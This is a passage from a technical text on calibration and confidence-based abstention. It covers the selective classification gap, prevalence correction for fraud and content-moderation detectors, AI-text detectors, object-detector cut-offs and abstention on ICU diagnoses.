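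Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which can give neighbouring scores the same value. Suppose that, in a small calibration sample, seven of ten cases from the 80% group are right and so are eight of ten from the 60% group. Isotonic regression cannot give the 60% group the higher value, so it gives both groups 15/20, or 0.75. At a threshold of 0.75, the system then acts on both groups, and its loss rises from 620 to 740. A tie can be an improvement if the raw scores really did put the worse group first. Histogram binning creates more ties because it assigns one value to a whole interval of scores. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for abstention, citing earlier experiments in which it consistently lowered the AUROC.

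For yes/no questions, recalibration often adds a fitted offset to the logit, which can change which answers have the highest confidence. For example, a "yes" with a logit of 1 has a confidence of 0.73, and a "no" with a logit of −1.2 has a confidence of 0.77. An offset of 0.5 changes these to 0.82 and 0.67, so the "yes" now has the higher confidence. The offset also turns a "no" with a logit of −0.3 into a "yes", so accuracy can change too. A detector's ordinary AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of cases by probability of "yes", which the offset preserves. A team that checks only this AUROC will therefore miss the effect on abstention.

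Recalibrating each group with its own map preserves the order within each group but can change the order across groups. Suppose answers to billing tickets with a confidence of 0.80 are right 60% of the time, and answers to technical tickets with a confidence of 0.75 are right 85% of the time. Recalibrating the two types separately ranks these technical answers above the billing answers. This corrects the ranking because it uses the ticket type, which the original confidence left out.

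### The selective classification gap

AUROC measures how good a ranking is, but not how much a better one would help at a particular coverage. For this, Rabanser and Papernot compare a system with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a share $a$ of all answers is correct, the oracle makes no errors up to a coverage of $a$. After that it has run out of correct answers, so its accuracy at coverage $c$ is

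$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) illustrates the curve with a model that is right 40% of the time. Its best possible accuracy is 100% up to 40% coverage and falls to 50% at 80% coverage. The selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. In the running example, the calibrated system is 88.6% accurate at 70% coverage, where the oracle makes no errors, so the gap is 11.4 percentage points. The area under the gap over all coverages is the excess AURC (E-AURC).

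Bad ranking causes only part of this gap. The calibrated system already orders cases by their true probability of being right, but some answers with an 80% chance of being right are still wrong. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the system's answer to case $x$ is right, $A$ the set of accepted cases, and $A^*$ an equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. The proof by Rabanser and Papernot begins by splitting the gap into two parts:

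$$\Delta(c) = \bigl(\overline{\mathrm{acc}} - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A]\bigr).$$

The second bracket is the ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. For the system that always reports 0.78, the gap at 70% coverage is 22 points. Perfect ranking would remove 10.6 of those points and leave 11.4.

The full theorem gives an upper limit on the gap measured in a sample, as the sum of five terms:

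- Bayes noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases, for example because a ticket's wording fits two teams equally well.
- Approximation error is the shortfall of the model's answers from that best classifier on the same cases.
- Ranking error is the second bracket above.
- Statistical noise comes from testing on $n$ cases and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
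- Residual error covers imperfect training and distribution shift, along with smaller effects such as ties and an imprecisely set threshold.

The theorem works better as a list of possible causes of the gap than as a breakdown of its size, because its terms don't add up to the gap. For the system that always reports 0.78, the gap and the error rate are both 22 points. Bayes noise and approximation error together already equal 22 points, and adding the ranking error brings the total to 32.6. The printed formula for approximation error also doesn't match its description, because in a two-class problem it penalizes a model for correctly answering 0.

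The experiments support that use. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three kinds of network but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. In the paper's test of Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, moving from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion one raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered the E-AURC from 0.107 to 0.082.

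The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also contain questions that have a clear answer but are too hard for the model.

### Why studies disagree about calibration and abstention

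Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most methods for improving calibration either don't help identify wrong answers or make it harder. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually helps. The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish methods that retrain the model from methods that adjust its output.

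Zhu and colleagues mainly tested methods applied during training. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the results were as follows:

| Training method | AUROC of confidence | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing (moves some target probability to wrong classes) | 0.819 | 0.0245 |
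| Focal loss (gives easy examples less weight) | 0.907 | 0.0107 |

Mixup lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss lowered it to 0.016. Ranking got clearly worse with mixup but barely changed with focal loss. The invariance proof doesn't apply to any of these methods, because each produces a different network with different answers. Label smoothing, for instance, lowered confidence in correct answers, so it overlapped more with confidence in wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup improved the AURC of three of the four networks tested. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm to ranking on the larger ImageNet dataset, and from methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

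Temperature scaling doesn't change the network or its answers. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on separate validation data, scaling made the ranking slightly worse. Even the best temperature for the test set, which nobody could know in advance, improved the ranking only negligibly.

Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 523 ImageNet classifiers, and it raised the AUROC of most of them. Models that received a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, tended to improve, while those that received one above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues were concerned with overconfident networks, which would normally receive a temperature above 1, so the slight harm they saw fits this pattern.

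*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also supports this. It tested more than 20 adjustments on 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the ones that were easy to improve were the underconfident ones. This is probably because these models spread small probabilities over hundreds of implausible classes. Lowering the temperature removes most of that probability and ranks cases by how far the top class leads the plausible alternatives. After the adjustments, models of similar accuracy had similar selective performance, so the poor rankers' logits already contained the information needed to rank cases well.

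Calibration can therefore improve, worsen or preserve the ranking, depending on the method and the model. ECE is also not a substitute for measuring the ranking directly. Across all 523 models, Galil and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between ECE and AUROC, so better-calibrated models tended to rank better. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models.

### A higher ECE with a better ranking

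Decision models show the same separation. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, compare three that work in Chinese, on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions. The largest model has the highest ECE, but it is the best of the three for deferring its least confident decisions:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | E-AURC | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 0.0027 | 0.0189 | 92.5% |
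| 2 billion | 84.1% | 0.0064 | 0.0175 | 93.2% |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 0.0100 | 0.0148 | 94.7% |

Deferring the least confident 20% is a quota that depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so the higher ECE cannot affect the result. Part of the largest model's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes. Its lower E-AURC suggests that it also ranks its mistakes better, although Galil and colleagues warn that E-AURC is still sensitive to accuracy.

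The comparison of ECEs is misleading because the benchmark pools four domains. The largest model has a lower ECE than the smallest in medicine (0.0025 against 0.0112), law (0.0202 against 0.0405) and finance (0.0165 against 0.0245). Its ECE is higher only in the general domain (0.0291 against 0.0168). The smallest model is overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors cancel when the domains share a bin.

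Its single fitted temperature caused part of the problem. On fixed logits, the temperature lowered the pooled ECE from 0.0107 to 0.0028 but raised the medical ECE from 0.0017 to 0.0113. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each known domain, which would also change the ranking of the pooled cases. A high ECE does not generally indicate good ranking. A later 4-billion-parameter version, which they also trained to extract names and other spans from text, had both a lower pooled ECE (0.0014) and a lower E-AURC (0.0135).

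### A diagnostic procedure

Diagnosis requires labelled cases that resemble those the system will meet, are scored with the same prompt and settings, and were not used to fit the confidence. Two hundred cases are enough to find a large fault. In the running example, that many would estimate the AUROC of 0.78 to within about 0.07 either way, which is too coarse to distinguish it from 0.73. A thousand cases would narrow the margin to about 0.03.

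A reliability diagram is the best place to start. It groups cases by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. Unlike the ECE, the diagram shows the direction of the error and whether it occurs near the threshold. Each domain should have its own diagram in addition to the pooled one, because errors in different domains can cancel when the data are combined.

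The next step is to compute the AUROC of confidence and plot the risk-coverage curve alongside the oracle's. The curve can show problems that aren't visible in a summary number. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, the image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so it is the better choice for a user who needs 95% accuracy, despite its worse AURC.

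Raising the threshold should lower selective risk, or at least not increase it. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this holds exactly when there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which the system is more accurate than across all cases above the band. If the running example's 95%-accurate group had a confidence of 0.80 and its 80%-accurate group a confidence of 0.95, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 would increase selective risk from 11.4% to 20%.

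Doku found such reversals in film recommendations when the test data came from a later period than the training data. Confidence based on the number of past ratings produced three reversals, as many as random abstention did. A system that gives every case the same confidence also passes this check, so passing it isn't enough.

The results then point to different repairs:

| Reliability diagram | AUROC | Risk-coverage curve | What to do |
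|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | Well above 0.5 | Risk falls as coverage falls | Use the threshold implied by the costs |
| Off the diagonal | Well above 0.5 | Risk falls as coverage falls | Recalibrate, or use a quota |
| On the diagonal | Near 0.5 | Almost flat | Find another confidence signal |
| Off the diagonal | Near 0.5 | Almost flat | Find another signal, then recalibrate it |
| Either | Well above 0.5 | Flat or rising among the most confident cases | Look for ties at the ceiling and confident errors |
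| On the diagonal | Well above 0.5 | Risk too high at every useful coverage | Improve the answers, or escalate more |

When both faults are present, you can compare their effects by fitting a recalibration map on half of the labelled cases and measuring the total cost on the other half before and after recalibration. In the running example with 0.20 added and errors that cost 10, recalibration lowers the total cost from 1,100 to 1,000, because the tied cases drop to 0.89, below the threshold of 0.90. The best policy would cost 800, so 100 of the excess cost comes from the wrong scale and 200 from the lost ranking.

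If the ranking is poor, a further test can show whether a better one is possible. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on a classifier's internal features to predict its errors. On CIFAR-100 it predicted them clearly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with or without temperature scaling, but it improved little on the average of five networks. They score both predictors by squared error, which improves with a better scale as well as a better ranking. With 0.10 subtracted from the confidences in the running example, a predictor that output the true probabilities would have a squared error 0.01 lower, even though it ranked the cases identically. It is safer to recalibrate the confidence first, or to compare AUROCs.

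*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) applies the same distinction to language models that reason before answering. If the token probabilities already rank answers well, its method only recalibrates them with isotonic regression. Otherwise it learns a new score from the model's internal state, then recalibrates that score. Both steps use agreement between two answers to the same question in place of correctness labels. The confidence is therefore an estimate of whether the model would repeat its answer, and it will be too high wherever the model tends to repeat a mistake.

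## Flagging and alarms in detection tasks

Content filters, fraud checks and smoke alarms classify each case as positive or negative, and the correct label is usually negative. A random sample contains few positives, so researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. A detector can pass every check in the diagnostic procedure on such a set and still report probabilities that are far too high in actual use.

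Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. If a bank blocks a legitimate payment, the customer will complain, but a fraudulent payment that goes through looks like any other until someone reports it.

### How prevalence changes a probability

Suppose a fraud detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the payments are fraudulent, and it gives a payment a score of 0.90. That score corresponds to odds of fraud of 9 to 1. The odds before scoring were 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplied them by 9. In live traffic where 2% of payments are fraudulent, the odds start at 1 to 49. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 49, which makes the probability of fraud 9/58, or about 0.155.

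For a score $p$, a prevalence $\pi$ in the test set and a prevalence $\pi'$ in use, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The correction multiplies the odds of every case by the same number (here 1/49), so the order of the cases and the detector's ordinary AUROC stay the same. It requires an estimate of the live prevalence. A random sample of 1,000 payments would contain about 20 frauds, which would only narrow the prevalence to between roughly 1.1% and 2.9%. A score of 0.90 could then correspond to a corrected probability from 0.09 to 0.21.

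The calculation assumes that only the prevalence of fraud has changed, so live frauds must resemble the frauds in the test set, and live genuine payments must resemble the genuine ones. If the test set's builders picked genuine payments that resemble fraud, live genuine payments will reach 0.90 less often than those in the test set, and the probability that a payment scored 0.90 is fraudulent will be higher than 0.155. If fraudsters have found methods that the detector scores low, payments with low scores are more likely to be fraudulent than the formula implies.

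### A review band on the wrong scale

In the earlier fraud example, the system blocks a payment at 0.75 or above, accepts it at 0.05 or below, and sends everything in between to a person. If the team applies these thresholds to scores from the balanced test set, most of the decisions below are wrong:

| Score | Decision on the score | Probability at 2% prevalence | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
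| 0.05 | Accept | 0.001 | Accept |
| 0.50 | Review | 0.020 | Accept |
| 0.75 | Block | 0.058 | Review |
| 0.90 | Block | 0.155 | Review |
| 0.99 | Block | 0.669 | Review |
| 0.995 | Block | 0.802 | Block |

On the scale of the old scores, the correct band runs from 0.72 to 0.993. Almost all the payments that reviewers receive are therefore ones the system should have accepted, while the system blocks the ones they should have seen. A wrongly blocked payment costs 4 in that example, so blocking the payment that scores 0.90 has an expected cost of 3.38, compared with 1 for a review. The reviewers will find fraud in fewer than 6% of their cases, but they never see the wrongly blocked payments, so they may not discover the problem.

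Correcting the probabilities or moving the thresholds would fix this, but with an upper threshold of 0.993, even a small error in a score can change the decision. A payment at 0.99 should go to a person and one at 0.995 should not, so the detector's scores must stay accurate and distinct very close to 1.

### Content moderation

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared 13 models as content moderators. Six were general-purpose open language models, four were built for moderation ("guards") and three were reference models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The test items came from seven existing benchmarks and included toxic remarks, attempts to trick chatbots and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each benchmark supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The general-purpose models, which are well behind today's best, either flagged an item or let it pass, and Hu used the probability of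 the chosen option as the model's confidence.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
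| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged most of the harmless items, while OLMo missed more than half of the harmful ones. Yet OLMo's ECE was as low as the most accurate model's, so a team that chose a moderator by calibration alone could pick the one that misses the most harmful items. The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models (4% to 19%, against an average of 33%). But one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items, and its policy covers only four types of harm.

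All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no labels, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot move a probability across 0.5. After scaling, Llama still flags 85% of harmless items, but with less confidence. Scaling also preserves the ranking when there are only two options. More training could change the labels, since a version of Llama that learned to reason before deciding had 16.5% false alarms and 20.8% misses.

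Temperature scaling leaves the labels unchanged only if the decision threshold is 0.5. With Llama's temperature of 9.0, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.75 or higher and reviews those between 0.05 and 0.75. It would remove this post before scaling but review it after scaling. Also correcting for a prevalence of 2% lowers the probability to about 0.03, so the platform would leave the post up.

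Passing the less confident half of the items to a person lowered the error rate on the other half for every model. The rate fell by two-thirds for Qwen2.5-32B but by less than a quarter for OLMo, because OLMo's confidence scores are poor at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Few platforms could afford to review half of their posts. When only the least confident 20% of items went to a person, the error rates on the rest were 7.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 29.0% for OLMo.

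These error rates give harmful and harmless items equal weight, which real traffic does not. On the balanced set, 83% of Qwen2.5-32B's flags are right. If 2% of posts were harmful and its rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, only 9% would be. Hu weighs the two errors with the formula

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss},$$

where FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. By this measure OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare. At a prevalence of 2% and equal costs, however, OLMo costs 0.107 per post, while a system that never flags anything costs 0.02. A miss has to cost about ten false alarms before any of the six models is worth using at its default threshold.

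The benchmark alone can't establish how accurate these projections are. XSTest, one of its seven sources, includes harmless requests written to sound dangerous, so ordinary posts may set off far fewer false alarms. The items are also in English and lack any surrounding conversation. A platform would have to label a random sample of its own posts to estimate its false-alarm rate and the prevalence of harmful posts. It would need to label many more to find enough harmful posts to estimate its miss rate.

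The error rates also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false alarms on a benchmark of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its misses fell from 80% to 2%. A threshold fitted before such a change would no longer work after it.

### AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can have a wrong scale or a bad ranking. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, compared 3,811 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT's release with text from AI models. Ozaman trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, on part of the collection, and it had an ordinary AUROC of 0.998 on the test passages. At the default threshold of 0.5, however, it flagged 7.6% of the human passages and 24.4% of human excerpts cut to 50 words. The detector still ranked new human writing well, but it needed a different threshold. It did worse on short excerpts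 partly because the AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it associated brevity with AI.

Raising the threshold fixed most of this. Ozaman set the new threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 391 human-written passages on topics it had not seen in training. On the test passages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.8%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of text from the AI models it had trained on. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, the share of correct flags would rise from about 41% to 86%.

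With the new threshold, detection of text from KazLLM, a model built for Kazakh, fell from 86% to 47%, because the ranking was weaker for unfamiliar AI models. The threshold is also uncertain, since only about four of the 391 passages determine it. Ozaman calculates that a threshold set this way to give 1% false alarms can have a true false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.6%. A later check found that about a third of the human passages were truncated, badly translated or otherwise defective, so the rates apply better to web text than to students' essays.

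Changing the threshold did not fix the five public detectors that Ozaman tested, all trained on English. One of them, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the human passages. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, 93% of Fakespot's flags would fall on honest writers. The five detectors had AUROCs between 0.29 and 0.65, so no threshold could work well. When Ozaman raised the thresholds to bring the false-alarm rate down to 1%, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the AI text.

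mDeBERTa's own ranking collapsed when Ozaman converted the passages from Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet that Kazakhstan is introducing. Its AUROC dropped to 0.384, worse than chance. Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring raised the detection rate from 0% to 99% at the same threshold, which no recalibration of the scores could have done.

#### Short passages

The length of a text can shift the threshold even when the detector stays the same. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied detectors that average a score over all tokens in a passage. Averages over few tokens vary more, so more human passages cross a fixed line by chance. If a threshold gives a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ at $n_0$ tokens, and the average score of human text doesn't depend on length, the rate at $n$ tokens is

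$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share $1-\alpha$ of it lies. For a threshold set at 5% on 200-token passages, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens.

The detector Binoculars, which compares how predictable a passage is to two language models, came close to this with 29.4%. A simpler detector based on the average log-probability of the tokens went the other way, to 1.0%. It gives human text lower scores when the passage is short, presumably because the model has less context to predict from. Raising every threshold for short texts would therefore make the simpler detector even worse at catching AI text.

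Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false-alarm rate to 5% at every length, but short passages still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. Binoculars caught 59.1% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. If 5% of passages were AI-written, 38% of its flags would be correct at 200 tokens and 10% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector abstain on any range of lengths where it can't reach a chosen detection rate. When the required rate was 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave verdicts. At 80%, every detector abstained at every length they tested.

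#### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, use a detector to classify scientific peer reviews as human-written, human-written but polished by an AI model, or entirely AI-written. Different AI models tend to make similar points about the same paper, so the detector compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews. Cases with a confidence below 0.80 go to a person. The detector classifies the remaining 79% of reviews with an accuracy of 94.7%.

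Duarte and colleagues call the confidence well calibrated because it averages 0.91 for correct answers and 0.72 for wrong ones. That difference is evidence of good ranking, not of calibration. But the two averages and the published error rates for each class together imply an average confidence of about 0.89 and an accuracy of about 88%, so confidence roughly matches accuracy overall.

Prevalence also affects how often the detector's flags are correct. About 31% of the reviews in the data were entirely AI-written, and 93% of the detector's "AI-written" verdicts were right. If only 5% of reviews were AI-written, about 62% of those verdicts would be right at the same error rates. The detector also missed more AI-written reviews when they came from models it had not trained on. It identified 67% of them instead of 91%, and usually classified the rest as polished human work. A review threshold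 catches these mistakes only if the detector assigns them low confidence.

### Object detectors and the cut-off for existence

An object detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a class and a confidence. It proposes many more boxes than there are objects, so the software discards those below a cut-off. In a car, the route planner receives only the remaining boxes. If the cut-off is 0.25 and a pedestrian's box has a confidence of 0.24, the software discards the box without human review, and the planner acts as if the detector were confident that nobody was there.

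The right confidence cut-off differs between detectors. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues criticize the common practice of measuring calibration only on boxes with confidence scores above 0.30, because it favours some detectors over others. Average precision, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't help in choosing a cut-off because it summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is highest when the detector keeps every box.

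A detector's boxes are calibrated when, for example, 80% of those with a confidence of 0.80 match a real object. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to one detector and reduced its calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points, while average precision stayed at 44.1. The labelled images used for fitting had to come from the same source as the test images; when they came from a different dataset, the error rose to 14.2 points.

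This kind of calibration covers only the boxes a detector draws. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and a detector draws 40 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.90. If 36 of the boxes are right, the detector is perfectly calibrated but misses 64 people. Recalibration can change the number of misses only by moving existing boxes across the confidence cut-off.

Detectors can miss many objects when conditions change. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) trained detectors on one collection of driving images and tested them on another. One of these detectors missed 58.1% of the objects at its chosen cut-offs, although only 13.2% of the boxes it kept were wrong, according to a summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026).

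#### Choosing a cut-off from a miss rate

A team that cares most about avoiding misses can set the cut-off directly from labelled positives, without calibrated probabilities. Sandireddy (2026) did this for two public detectors in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, scoring each image by its most confident box. Both detectors separated images with fire or smoke from the rest almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99, but at a cut-off of 0.5 one missed 17.3% of the positive images and the other missed 8.4%.

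To limit misses to 5%, Sandireddy sorts the scores of held-out images that show fire or smoke and sets the cut-off near the bottom. With 999 such images, the cut-off would be the 50th lowest score. A new fire or smoke image's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 positions among them, so it has at most a 5% chance of being below the cut-off. The median cut-offs were 0.277 for the first detector and 0.420 for the second. Both detectors then missed just under 5% of fire or smoke images, and they raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the other images, respectively.

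How common fires are affects the workload but not the guarantee. A camera that takes one picture a minute would produce about 33 false alarms a day at a rate of 2.3%, if its pictures resembled the test images. Lowering the permitted miss rate to 1% would raise this to about 132 a day. The guarantee also holds only on average across positive images. The detectors missed more than 8% of images that showed smoke without flames, often the earliest sign of a fire.

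The cut-off a detector needs also depends on weather and darkness. Taylor and colleagues allowed a detector to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a cut-off chosen on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate cut-offs for each condition brought the misses back to 20%, but at night they let through 43 to 117 false boxes per image. No planner could brake for all of them, so a guarantee on misses is of little use unless someone also checks the number of false alarms.

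They therefore propose choosing the exchange rate instead, meaning the number of false alarms, $\lambda$, that avoiding one miss is worth. The software then keeps a box when its probability of being a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is the same rule given earlier for yes/no questions. For $\lambda = 10$, the cut-off is 0.091. The rule depends on calibration, and in fog the probabilities near that cut-off were too low, since 17% of those boxes were real. The software was therefore probably discarding boxes worth keeping, and recalibrating for fog would recover some of them.

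The detector drew no matching box for 11% to 18% of the objects, even with the cut-off at 0.001. It therefore cannot reach a miss rate of 10% in those conditions, whatever the cut-off or recalibration. Sandireddy's fire detectors had the same limit, with some missed fires scoring 0.00.

Oksuz and colleagues escalate the whole image to a person when the average uncertainty ($1-\hat{p}$) of its three most confident boxes exceeds a threshold. To set this threshold without unfamiliar images, they blacked out the known objects in ordinary images and treated the results as images to reject. On driving data, the score separated images with known objects from images without any, with a standard AUROC of about 0.97. But an image with three confidently detected cars passes this test even if the detector missed the pedestrian between them.

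## Rare classes and groups that an average conceals

Suppose a system sorts tickets from two equally large groups of customers and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. It is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, although the ECE within each group is 0.10. If an error has a loss of 4 and an escalation a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.75, so the system never escalates a ticket. It should escalate all of group B's tickets, because acting on one has an expected loss of 1.20. If an error instead has a loss of 8, the threshold rises to 0.875 and the system escalates every ticket. Group A is then worse off, because the system would get 90% of that group's tickets right.

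Recalibrating the two groups separately would solve both problems, as it did for the billing and technical tickets earlier. A single recalibration map could not, because every ticket has the same score.

### Abstention on 25 diagnoses

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for hidden failures in models that estimated the probability that an intensive care patient had each of 25 conditions. They paired patients' measurements over time with chest X-rays, using the public MIMIC datasets from a Boston hospital. In the training data, the most common condition, fluid and electrolyte disorders, affected 45% of patients, and the rarest, a group of upper respiratory diseases, affected 6%.

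One model used only the records, one used only the X-rays, and three (DrFuse, MeTra and MedFuse) used both. The researchers withheld the predictions closest to 50%, computed the ordinary AUROC on the remaining patients, and summarized the results over a range of thresholds as a "selective AUROC". They also tried changes to MedFuse, including temperature scaling and up-weighting. Up-weighting makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more in training.

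| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.54 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.32 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse with up-weighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Abstention lowered the average AUROC of all five unmodified models, even though it is meant to leave the cases a model handles best. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration in the rarer class. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49.2 points among patients who had a given condition and 8.9 among those who did not. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger calibration error among patients who had them tended to have a lower selective AUROC.

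The last two rows of the table don't fit this explanation well. Temperature scaling slightly improved the ECE but left the selective AUROC unchanged, as expected, because it cannot reorder the confidences on yes/no questions. Up-weighting raised the selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 while the ECE more than doubled. Up-weighting also cut the error among the ill to 8.4 points, which would support the explanation if that error measured miscalibration.

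### Calibration error among the ill

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of a disease, and a model reports that risk for every patient. It always answers "no" with 90% confidence and is right for 900 patients, so its ECE is zero. But all 100 ill patients receive a wrong answer with 90% confidence, an error of 90 points, while the error among the 900 healthy patients is 10 points. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a large calibration error among the ill, because calibration requires that 10% of the patients given a 10% risk be ill but does not specify what risk each ill patient should get.

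The same calculation works for any mix of risks. If a model reports a risk $p$, it falls short of the truth by $1-p$ for an ill patient and exceeds it by $p$ for a healthy one. When the average reported risk equals the prevalence $\pi$, these errors satisfy

$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}[1-p \mid \text{ill}] = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{healthy}].$$

The average error among the ill is then $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the error among the healthy, or nine times for a disease with a prevalence of 10%.

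MedFuse's results match this closely. Acute renal failure had a prevalence of 32.3%, which implies a ratio of 2.09. Using bins with equal numbers of patients, Lechuga López and colleagues found errors of 54.1 and 25.8 points, a ratio that is also 2.09. For all 25 conditions, the ratio is within 16% of the one that prevalence implies. The gap between ill and healthy patients therefore comes mostly from how rare the conditions are, not from overconfidence. The paper's printed definition groups patients by predicted class, which would give zero for a calibrated model, but its calculation groups them by true diagnosis.

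### How abstention changes the mix of patients

The selective AUROC has a related problem, because abstention changes which patients are included in the calculation. Suppose a calibrated model gives 600 patients a risk of 2%, 300 a risk of 10% and 100 a risk of 60%. Its AUROC is 0.85. The model is least confident about the patients at 60%, followed by those at 10%, so withholding 300 predictions removes all the patients at 60% and 200 of those at 10%. The remaining ill patients have predicted risks similar to those of the healthy ones, and the AUROC drops to 0.66. Yet abstention has worked as intended, because the error rate falls from 8.2% to 3.1%.

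Up-weighting roughly multiplies the odds of illness. Multiplying the odds in this example by 9 changes the reported risks to 16%, 50% and 93%. They average 34%, although only 10% of the patients are ill, so the model is badly calibrated. The order of the risks is the same, but the model is now least confident about the 300 patients whose true risk is 10%. Withholding their predictions leaves the high-risk patients in, and the AUROC rises to 0.88.

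Up-weighting doesn't necessarily improve the decisions. On the same 300 referrals, the calibrated model misses 22 ill patients and raises no false alarms, while the up-weighted model misses 12 and raises 40. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than four false alarms.

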